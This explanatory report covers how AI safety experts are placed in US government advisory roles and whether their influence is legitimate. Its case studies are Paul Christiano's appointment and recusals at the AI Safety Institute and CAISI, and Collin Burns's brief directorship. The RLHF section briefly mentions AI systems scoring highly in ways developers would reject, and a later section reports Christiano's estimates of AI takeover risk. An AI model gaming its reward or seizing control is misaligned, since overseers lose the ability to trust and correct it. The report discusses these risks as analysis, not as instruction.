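# How AI safety experts are placed in government advisory roles, and whether their influence is legitimate

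## Four ways into government for outside experts

AI safety experts study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, and what developers and governments can do to prevent it. Some are alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend; others specialise in testing, security or policy. Since 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries have set up public bodies to examine the most capable AI models, and have drawn on people from outside the civil service to staff and advise them. The pool of such experts is small, and many of them have worked for the companies whose models governments want to examine, or have depended on grants from a single philanthropic network, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). This is why people dispute whether these experts should influence public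 decisions, and on whose authority.

Governments look outside mainly because few people with the relevant training come to work for them. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), 1.96% of those who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 took government jobs, while nearly 63% went into industry. The government share has risen from 0.7% in 2021, but it still amounts to only about nine people out of some 460. New doctorates are also a rough proxy for the relevant expertise, since the survey misses researchers who move in mid-career.

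Pay explains part of the shortage. Most federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, a 15-grade scale that aims at equal pay for substantially equal work within a local area, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*. An agency on that scale cannot simply match a company's offer. Federal hiring is also slow and hard to navigate, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity adviser's profile of a nonprofit that places technical specialists in government. The profile seeks donations for the nonprofit, and its figure of under 1% of AI PhDs entering government is out of date. Citizenship requirements for competitive federal posts are a further obstacle, since 55% of the people who completed doctorates in AI software fields at US institutions in 2024 were not US residents, by Stanford HAI's count.

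An agency that cannot recruit a specialist for a whole career can appoint one temporarily, borrow one from another organization, use a draft written by a think tank, or convene a panel. These four routes differ most in what the expert is allowed to do.

### Direct appointment

In a direct appointment, the expert personally holds a public post, with its duties and powers. Only this route lets an outsider make decisions, and how much they can decide depends on the body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. A researcher in charge of testing at such an institute could choose which dangers to look for and write guidance that companies might follow, but could not keep a model off the market. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast,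 has regulatory powers.

US law offers several kinds of appointment. Agencies usually fill ordinary civil service posts by comparing applicants. After a probationary year, an employee is entitled to at least 30 days' written notice before removal and can appeal the removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Where competitive examination is impracticable, agencies can hire through the excepted service, which has its own hiring rules and employs about a third of the federal workforce. Short-term jobs that meet a critical hiring need can qualify.

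The president or his delegates choose political appointees. These appointees typically make policy or work closely with an agency head, lack the usual notice and appeal rights, and cannot expect to stay when the administration leaves.

The boundary between these forms has recently moved. In June 2026 President Trump placed about 8,000 positions in a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career staff whose work influences policy. One sign that a post belongs in the category is that its holder reads or circulates draft regulations, as an AI specialist in a policy office would almost certainly do. Agencies must generally still hire for these posts by competitive standards (Congressional Research Service, *Schedule Policy/Career*, 2026), but the holders lose the ordinary protections against removal. Federal employee unions have challenged the scheme in court.

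"Special government employee" is a category in ethics law more than a kind of job. It covers people who perform temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Conflict-of-interest law applies to them in a modified form. The federal ethics guide *Special Government Employees* explains that Congress concluded the government could not obtain the expertise it needed if experts had to give up their private careers for a short period of service.

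British ministers can use a direct ministerial appointment to choose an outsider to lead a review, advise on a subject or chair a temporary body without holding an open competition. The independent commissioner who oversees appointments to many standing public bodies does not regulate direct appointments. They are faster, but the government lacks the evidence a competition would have provided about why it chose this person over others.

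### Placed staff

Placed staff work inside a government office while a nonprofit, university or company selects or pays them. They draft documents and give briefings, but the official they work for makes the decisions, at least formally.

The main US form is the IPA assignment, a temporary loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The federal Office of Personnel Management's guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, sets out the terms. A loan can last two years, and the head of the borrowing agency can extend it for two more. The lender must have employed the person for at least 90 days. Someone on loan may lead a project and assign work, but may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. Universities and state and local governments can lend staff, as can other organisations that the borrowing agency itself certifies, based on documents that include proof of nonprofit status.

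The split of costs is negotiable, and the agency may cover all, some or none of them. OPM advises that the organisation that benefits most should pay the larger share, unless it lacks the resources. Read strictly, this implies that a nonprofit paying a borrowed expert's whole salary expects most of the benefit. Presumably the agency's tight budget is often the reason instead, but an agency that accepts free labour ought to know which reason applies.

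These loans get little outside scrutiny. Agencies do not need OPM's approval for an assignment and no longer have to send it the agreements. OPM's list of organisations with such agreements is based on information agencies submitted in fiscal year 2010, before any of the AI bodies in question existed.

### Intermediaries

An intermediary is an outside organisation, such as a think tank, that supplies government with people, analysis or drafts. Its staff need no public post, so this route has no legal form of appointment. Officials are free to ignore their briefings and proposed text. But an office in which nobody knows the subject may find it much easier to edit a competent draft than to write its own, and the drafter will then have settled much of the content before any official decides.

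Testimony to Congress is the most visible way outside experts advise government. Stanford HAI counted 5 AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Over the same period, industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, making it the largest group, while academia's fell to 15%. The count includes every kind of AI witness, so it does not show how many were safety specialists. It also omits private memos and draft clauses, which leave no comparable public record.

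### Advisory panels

An advisory panel examines a question and reports to officials, who decide what to do with the report. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers many such panels. It generally applies to a group that the president or an agency establishes, or manages and controls, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023, more than half of them required by statute.

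A committee of this kind needs a public charter. It must also open its meetings and records to the public, with some exceptions, and its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. An agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must file a plan for achieving this balance. The standard is demanding for AI, because specialists disagree about which risks deserve attention at all, and a panel of excellent researchers could easily share one view.

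The act does not cover several kinds of group, including bodies that the executive branch does not actually manage or control, groups that meet to give individual advice or exchange facts, and subcommittees that report only to a parent committee. Courts can decide whether a group is covered. In a case brought by two advocacy organisations, a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the Energy Department's Climate Working Group was an advisory committee and that the department had broken the law in forming it, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The energy secretary had picked the group's five scientists himself, and records that the judge ordered released indicate at least 18 secret meetings, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. Although the group could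 only report, the department had convened it as part of an effort to undo the federal finding on which greenhouse gas regulation rests.

Experts with more power over policy do not necessarily face stricter disclosure rules. Members of a formal committee cannot make decisions but work under strict disclosure rules, while a think tank employee who writes text that an official later adopts works under very few such rules.

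### Acceptance and legitimacy

An appointment is accepted if people regard it as rightful, which surveys can measure. Legitimacy is whether the exercise of influence is actually rightful, and establishing that takes argument as well as survey evidence. Public acceptance can differ from legitimacy. Most people have never heard of an IPA assignment, so their silence about one hardly counts as approval, and a hostile campaign can turn the public against an entirely proper appointment. US law considers both impartiality, which bears on legitimacy, and public confidence in that impartiality, which is a matter of acceptance. In the Senior Executive Service, the corps of top federal managers, an agency may reserve a post for career staff only where this is necessary "to ensure impartiality, or the public's confidence in the impartiality, of the Government".

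Political scientists further divide legitimacy by its source. Input legitimacy comes from authorisation by the people, normally through elections and officials who answer to elected leaders. Output legitimacy comes from good results. Fritz Scharpf drew this distinction, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair and open process for turning public input into results.

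An appointment can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. Suppose a researcher on loan to an agency finds a flaw in a safety test and so stops the agency from giving a dangerous model a clean result. The output is good, but no elected official chose the researcher, and perhaps nobody outside the office knows about the loan. A minister's personal nominee may have clear authority but poor judgement. Some critics of the early safety institutes worried that close relations with industry might compromise the institutes' impartiality, according to a summary by Araujo and colleagues. This complaint is about throughput, so accurate test results would not fully answer it.

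In the dispute over Schedule Policy/Career, two of the standards conflict, and neither overrides the other. President Trump's order presents the change as restoring accountability. This is an argument from input legitimacy, that the president is elected by voters and should control those who shape policy. A defender of the older protections can reply that process suffers when superiors may dismiss a specialist without a hearing, because the specialist then has a reason to tell them what they want to hear.

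### Three questions about any appointment

Judging a particular case requires knowing, first, who authorised the role. Input legitimacy depends on a chain that runs from voters through elected leaders and officials to the expert. The chain is short when a minister appoints the expert, longer when an agency manager signs a loan agreement with a university, and possibly absent when a think tank sends a draft that nobody requested. Authorisation is also limited in scope, so inviting an expert to explain how a test works does not authorise them to set the pass mark.

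Who pays the expert also matters, as does what else the expert stands to gain. Salary is the most obvious interest, but shares in an AI company, the prospect of a job at one, and the prospect of more grants from a funder with views on policy also count. An IPA agreement for a borrowed expert should guarantee a return to the old position or a comparable one, which protects the expert but also maintains the tie to the lender. A sincere wish to advance a cause is an interest too. These interests matter more here than in many other fields because officials sought help on questions they could not judge for themselves, so they may be unable to tell if the advice favours someone.

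The remaining question is who can see, contest and end the influence, which are three separate abilities. A public list of post-holders lets people see who is there but gives them no way to object. In the climate case, outsiders contested a panel in court and obtained its records along the way. Either side can terminate an IPA assignment at any time, and a president can dismiss a political appointee, but the expert's work may last longer than the job. Once an agency has built a borrowed researcher's test into its procedures, the test stays in place after the loan ends, and successors who want to revisit it have to know where it came from.

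## Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute

Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. The press reported objections to his direct appointment before the government announced it. In September 2026, while still advising the same agency, he joined the board that controls OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the agency tests. The 2024 dispute was mainly about his beliefs, while the problem in 2026 was that he held two positions at once, which conflict-of-interest law covers much more directly than beliefs.

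### His work before government

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he ran the language model alignment team and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that made ChatGPT possible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, credits him in its profile *Paul Christiano* with leading the research on an early RLHF paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*.

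In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score, r. They adjust the model until its scores predict the choices, with the probability of a person preferring output A to output B given by e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). People should therefore prefer an output that scores one point higher than another in about 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the AI system itself to produce outputs that score highly. The method works for qualities such as helpfulness, which people can recognise but can't easily write down as a rule. Its weakness is that a system may score highly in ways its developers would reject, and Christiano's later warnings about AI rest largely on this possibility.

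After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. ARC also started ARC Evals, a project that tested other organisations' models and later became METR. So by 2024 he had already set up the kind of outside testing the government wanted to begin.

He also had close ties to effective altruism and its funders. Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a board member of the research nonprofit Ought and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks. In 2023 he joined the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board. He left the trust when he entered government.

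### The reported revolt at NIST

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to help carry out the tasks President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department the month before. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose scientists develop measurement methods and technical standards. NIST was used to measuring things that scientists already understood well, but nobody yet had a settled way to measure whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. The institute's budget was also small. In March 2024, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million to establish it.

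On the day of Schumer's announcement, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and with longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had supposedly ordered the appointment.

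The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not name. It did not say how many staff were involved, and it cited no letter or other document. It also did not say that its sources worked at NIST. A reporter would normally mention this because it strengthens a story, so perhaps the sources worked elsewhere, but an employee afraid of exposure might well have asked for a vaguer description. The report is compatible with either a broad protest or two or three unhappy scientists. VentureBeat published it before Raimondo, Christiano or the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had responded.

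No later report appears to have named anyone who resigned over the appointment, or to have established how many people threatened to. The story could still be true, because people often threaten to resign and then stay, but about all anyone can claim with confidence is that some NIST staff reportedly objected.

The one named expert in the article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, did not confirm the threats. He told VentureBeat that he understood the apprehension NIST scientists "would be having" about tests for hypothetical risks, and that Raimondo should reconsider if the appointment drove out the agency's best scientists. He also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that the executive order required. Christiano is a computer scientist, so Kaushik was more plausibly referring to skill in testing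 models than to expertise in pathogens or nuclear materials. Such testing requires skill in drawing out a model's abilities as well as specialists who can judge its answers. Kaushik thought the speed of the hire should be celebrated, given the deadlines in the order.

Concerns about the institute's openness had better support. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had written to NIST, criticising it for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competitive process for planned research grants connected with the institute. The letter was about a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, not about Christiano, but it shows that people with no known objection to him had already asked how the institute chose its partners.

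Critics of effective altruism argue that its concern with extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. A head of safety who shared that concern could neglect those harms or read ambiguous test results as signs of danger. But the executive order had asked for work on weapons risks, so elected leaders had already decided part of what Christiano would look for. Someone who thought the dangers were imaginary would also be biased. Publishing the test methods so that other scientists can repeat the tests guards against both biases better than looking for an expert with no opinions.

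Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment and four others to the institute's leadership in April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and conduct tests of the most advanced models, focusing on abilities relevant to national security. He would also contribute guidance on running such tests and reducing the risks they revealed. The department described his work at OpenAI and ARC but did not mention effective altruism or the reported objections.

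### What the "50% chance of doom" referred to

Press coverage of the announcement focused on Christiano's pessimism. SiliconANGLE (2024), a trade news site, identified him as the team member others had called a former "AI doomer". Ars Technica reported that he had once predicted a 50% chance of AI killing everyone.

That number comes from an April 2023 podcast, on which Christiano gave a roughly fifty-fifty chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. A few days later he published a post, *My views on "doom"*, which distinguished several outcomes that the word covers. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of that 20%, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for the remaining 9. He gave a 46% chance that humanity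 would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years.

Only the 46% comes close to the figure in the press, and it covers much more than mass death. It combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. By his numbers, most people survive in half of the takeover cases. "A 50% chance of AI killing everyone" therefore overstated his estimate of mass death, which was 20%, by about two and a half times. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day. Still, 20% is alarming, and readers who thought such beliefs disqualified him would probably not have changed their minds on seeing the correct figure.

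His forecasts from 2026 could cause similar confusion. In September, Christiano (2026) estimated in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. His estimate had not necessarily risen, because he was giving an order of magnitude and 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped and expected that they would not, so this was a conditional estimate rather than his forecast.

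### His work in the post, and the change of administration

Little public evidence shows what Christiano personally did at the institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Later that year it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Christiano's job description suggests that he had a large part in this work, but public accounts don't establish which tests he designed, whether he overruled anyone, or whether a company changed a product because of him. The public record therefore doesn't settle the dispute between his supporters and the people who feared for the institute's objectivity.

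Christiano had left OpenAI about three years before he joined the government, but he had only just left Anthropic's trust. Federal ethics rules treat an organisation that an official served as a trustee or employee within the past year as a possible source of partiality. The official is supposed to consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question his impartiality in a matter, and the agency can then let him take part or exclude him. It is not publicly known whether the institute made such a decision about Anthropic's models.

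President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano stayed, and he describes himself on his website as the former technical lead of both bodies. The Trump administration had little sympathy for Biden's AI policy, so keeping him on suggests that it valued his technical skill, although it may also have found him hard to replace.

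Christiano moved to a smaller role in the first half of 2026. Christiano and Wiblin say he was head of safety from 2024 to 2026. By early June, *Paul Christiano*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, listed him as a technical adviser at CAISI. By July he was running ARC again, which Wiblin calls his primary job.

### A seat on the board that controls OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The foundation is a nonprofit that controls and owns a large share of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. Christiano also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation described him, in the present tense, as a senior technical adviser at CAISI and cited his government experience under two administrations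 as a qualification.

Several press accounts got these positions wrong. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described Christiano's government role in the past tense and reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, wrote that he had led the agency, and Patel said the same in his spoken introduction, but Christiano had been its head of safety and never its director. The past tense is the most misleading error, because a serving official who joins a company's board might still be shaping how the government treats that company. A former official who joins one raises the familiar problem of the revolving door, and Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*,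 correctly described Christiano as a current adviser.

A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives the committee authority to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Readers quoted the passage on the online forum LessWrong, in a discussion of Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*. The US testing centre can't stop a release, so as one member of a private committee, Christiano shares a formal power that he never had as the government's head of AI safety. Several people in the discussion doubted that the committee would use this power against OpenAI's commercial interests.

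In his statement, Christiano argued that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He wrote that his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. He did not discuss his government role.

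Some alignment researchers objected for different reasons from those reported at NIST. One participant in the discussion resigned from Constellation, a research community in which Christiano has been influential, and argued that AI companies had captured the AI safety movement. This critic thought Christiano's association with OpenAI would commit him to not speaking honestly about such companies. Another participant thought it reasonable for some people to join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice, while others stayed independent. Christiano's statement was unusually blunt for a new director, which counts against the idea that the board seat had silenced him. But a director's candor is tested only when he disagrees with the company over something important.

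Asked about OpenAI shares in the same discussion, Christiano said that he had none when he joined NIST and has none now. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff, which he had not mentioned publicly before. According to the participant who asked, the agreement barred signatories from criticising the company and from interfering in its business relationships. Christiano disputed the legal and practical analysis behind that summary. In May 2024, a month after his appointment, OpenAI announced that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. Whatever the agreement's exact force, a promise not to criticise a company is relevant to an official who tests that company's models. A financial disclosure form would not necessarily reveal such a promise, because it can bind someone who owns no shares.

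### What conflict-of-interest law requires

The main federal conflict-of-interest rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208. It bars executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if someone else makes the decision. The rule also covers temporary experts who serve as special government employees. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful.

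The statute treats certain other interests as the employee's own, including those of a spouse or minor child, an organisation he serves as a director, and any organisation with which he is negotiating for a future position. Christiano owns no OpenAI shares, but the OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in the company, and because he is a director of the foundation, the law treats that stake as his. Because the statute also covers negotiations, his duty to stay out of OpenAI's affairs should have begun when he started negotiating for the seat, not on the day of the announcement. The foundation wrote that he "will recuse himself" but gave no date.

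A "particular matter" can be a contract, an investigation or the test of a named company's model. It can also be a rule or guideline aimed at a small and identifiable group of companies, but not a broad policy that affects many different interests. The effect on the financial interest must also be direct and predictable. Advice on whether the country should train more computer scientists would fall outside the statute, even though OpenAI might eventually hire some of them.

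An employee with a conflict of interest has three main ways to deal with it. He can stay out of the matter altogether (recusal), sell the asset that creates the conflict (divestment), or disclose the interest fully and get a written waiver in advance from the official who appointed him. To grant the waiver, that official must find the interest too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Divestment could not have helped Christiano, because his conflict comes from a position and he has no shares to sell. Unless he resigned from one of the two posts, he needed a recusal or a waiver.

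### Which tasks the recusal removes

A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement gives the terms of the recusal. As a senior technical adviser, Christiano is to stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and out of "all model evaluations". The second restriction also keeps him from testing the models of Anthropic, Google and every other developer.

Without the recusal, CAISI's tests of OpenAI's competitors would have been the hardest cases. If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a Google model, Google might delay the release and OpenAI might gain customers. A lawyer could argue that this effect is too uncertain to count as direct and predictable, in which case the statute might have allowed Christiano to take part. But Google would have had good reason to object to a director of the OpenAI Foundation examining its unreleased product. The recusal, as written, deals with this objection.

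It is less clear whether Christiano can take part in work that comes before or after a test. Suppose CAISI drafts guidance on how to check whether a model helps people to make weapons. The guidance names no company and evaluates no model, so on a narrow reading he could help to write it. But perhaps half a dozen developers build models advanced enough for the guidance to matter much, and OpenAI is one of them. A strict test would cost OpenAI more money than a lenient one. On a broad reading, the guidance is both related to OpenAI and part of model evaluation, so he should stay out. The broad reading is safer, because the design of a test can determine its result before anyone runs it. The same applies to advice on which safeguards developers should adopt.

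Recusal also does not fully solve the problem of access to information. CAISI may hold confidential details of competitors' unreleased models, and an adviser might learn of them in a meeting or from a shared document without taking part in an evaluation. Federal law forbids employees to disclose companies' trade secrets, so passing such details to OpenAI would be a crime. But a director can't forget what he knows when the committee discusses whether OpenAI should delay its own model. A dependable arrangement would also restrict which files he can open and which meetings he can attend. The foundation's footnote mentions no such restriction, though CAISI may have imposed one.

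Christiano can still give general scientific advice, for example on how alignment methods work, where research is heading or whom to hire, and advise on policy questions too broad to count as particular matters. That is a small part of the job the Commerce Department announced in 2024, in which tests of advanced models came first. The recusal protects CAISI's impartiality, but the government loses much of the expertise it hired him for. That loss was probably smaller after he moved to an advisory role than it would have been in 2024. A broad recusal still makes it fair to ask what the government gains from keeping him, and whether that is worth the doubts his second position creates.

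### The waivers for David Sacks

The White House used waivers to handle a different conflict of interest. David Sacks, a technology investor, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, serving as a special government employee while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm. Sacks and his firm sold some of their holdings, and the White House counsel's office granted him two waivers for interests that remained, one covering digital assets and one covering AI. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies, including at least 449 with some connection to AI. Sacks denied using his position to benefit himself.

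Christiano's arrangement is clearly stricter on impartiality. His recusal takes him away from work in which a conflict could arise, whereas the waivers let Sacks keep advising on policies that could affect his investments. Sacks also had more influence, since he helped shape AI policy for the whole government, while Christiano advised one technical agency. The waivers are more open, however, because an agency must give the public a copy on request, so outsiders can read the reasons and attack them, as Sacks's critics did. No equivalent rule requires an agency to publish an ordinary adviser's recusal, and the public learned of Christiano's from OpenAI's side.

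### Authority, interests and control

Christiano's authority in 2024 came from Raimondo, a cabinet secretary nominated by an elected president and confirmed by the Senate. The next administration in effect renewed that authority by keeping him on. Neither decision approved his later combination of posts. Ethics officials presumably reviewed that combination, but the Commerce Department has not said publicly who approved it or why.

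The government paid Christiano as head of AI safety, and ARC is now his main employer. He reports no OpenAI equity, so his interests in the company are mainly his duties as a director, his reputation, and his hope of making AI development safer from the inside.

The public can see that he holds both positions and can read one sentence about his recusal. Competitors could complain to CAISI or to the Commerce Department's inspector general, although they would struggle to find out which meetings he attends. The department can end his advisory role and he can resign from either post, but any test methods he helped design between 2024 and 2026 may well remain in use after he leaves.

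## Collin Burns and the US testing centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the US testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He left within days, and The Washington Post reported that the White House had forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration. Critics of Paul Christiano's appointment two years earlier had worried about his beliefs, but the reported objection to Burns was only about where he had worked. His replacement lasted three months, and by November the centre had no permanent director, had largely stopped publishing its findings and was answering informally to the White House.

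### The job Burns was to take

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025). When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as more or less the same.

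MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists the duties the Commerce Department gave the centre. It was to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a trade policy aim that is odd for a testing body. The director would therefore oversee tests of the leading American companies' models, including Anthropic's, while defending American industry abroad.

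### What happened in April

Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile. On Thursday 23 April 2026 the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Commerce had picked him and then changed its mind. By then the department had settled on Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The Post published its account on 24 April. About a week later a spokesperson for NIST, the centre's parent agency, confirmed Fall's role to the trade news site MeriTalk. If Burns had served four days when the first report appeared, he started no later than about Monday 20 April.

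The two newspapers gave different accounts. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, relaying the Post's version, reported that the White House discovered Burns had worked for Anthropic and that he was then asked to resign as director. In the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". She mentioned the dispute with Anthropic but did not give it as the reason.

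Mitchell relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and on the Commerce Department. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Commerce had an obvious reason to present the episode as an ordinary change of plan. The story originally said Burns would leave CAISI and was later corrected, so his exact position that day is unclear. The Post's version depends on someone who knew the White House's reasons, whom MeriTalk's summary does not identify.

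The accounts may not conflict on timing. Someone four days into a federal job is normally still completing paperwork and waiting for access to computer systems, so Burns could have been director while still in onboarding. The important disagreement is over who made the decision and why. Commerce described the decision as its own, while the Post traced it to the White House.

Later accounts mostly follow the Post, so they are weak confirmation. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Burns "was ousted just four days into his tenure", citing the Post's article. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, also states that the director was "hired and then fired within days". Its reporter had sources among former officials but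 did not attribute that statement to them. It is fairly safe to conclude that Burns had started work, but the explanation for his removal still rests mainly on one newspaper's reporting.

That explanation is also puzzling because Burns's employer was on his public profile, and Commerce must have known it when it hired him. The White House probably found out late, which would mean that it and Commerce had not agreed on the choice before he started.

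### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the use of the company's models in classified settings. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). The dispute went to court.

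By the time Burns was removed, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had given only about 40 organisations access to it. When Commerce picked Burns, then, one part of the government was treating his former employer as a threat while another was using its most powerful model.

### Three possible objections to Burns

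"Ties to Anthropic" could mean a financial interest, loyalty to a former employer or association with a political opponent. These call for different remedies.

AI companies commonly pay researchers partly in shares, so Burns may well have owned shares in Anthropic, but it is not publicly known whether he did. If so, he could have dealt with the conflict of interest in the same ways as any other official, which takes time but does not normally require dismissal. The administration also granted waivers to David Sacks, so it did not regard a financial stake as disqualifying in itself.

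Loyalty to former colleagues is harder to deal with than a financial interest, which can be sold. After about sixteen months at Anthropic, Burns might have gone easy on its models, or hoped to return there. He might also have unconsciously treated its testing methods as the natural standard for its competitors. The one-year rule on partiality that covered Christiano's link to Anthropic would have covered Burns too, and the usual remedy is recusal.

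Recusal would have required Burns, as director, to leave the centre's most urgent business to a deputy. In June Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models after Amazon's chief executive warned the Treasury secretary that users could get around their safeguards. Fall held technical meetings with the company, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The need for recusal is a better objection to Burns than the financial one. But if the administration had applied it consistently, it would also have worried about his years at OpenAI, and about Christiano, who kept his post at the centre despite past ties to both companies. The comparison is imperfect, since Christiano was not the director and had left Anthropic's trust two years earlier.

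Political association is the explanation that best fits the Post's account, because the quarrel was with Anthropic in particular. Putting a former employee in charge of the centre could have looked like a concession to the company. Axios' *They screwed us* quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who complained that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". Officials also disliked the company's use of a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". These remarks date from June and concern Anthropic, not Burns, but they show that people around the administration judged the company's associates partly by their politics.

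A president can reasonably refuse a policy post to someone he distrusts, and voters can hold him responsible for the choice. That argument is weaker for a post that mainly involves measurement, because a test should give the same result whichever party is in power. Rejecting candidates because of where they have worked would also shrink an already small pool. An AI company's standing with the White House can change within months, so researchers cannot know which job will later count against them.

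### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and had held posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office. He came from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, where he had been a vice president for nearly four years. His background was more in managing government science than in AI research, and he had no ties to a company the White House was fighting.

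On 20 July Commerce confirmed that Fall was resigning. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* quoted an official who said the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". Yet in April the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without mentioning a short term. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House ousted Fall too. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration had not disclosed a reason for the resignation.

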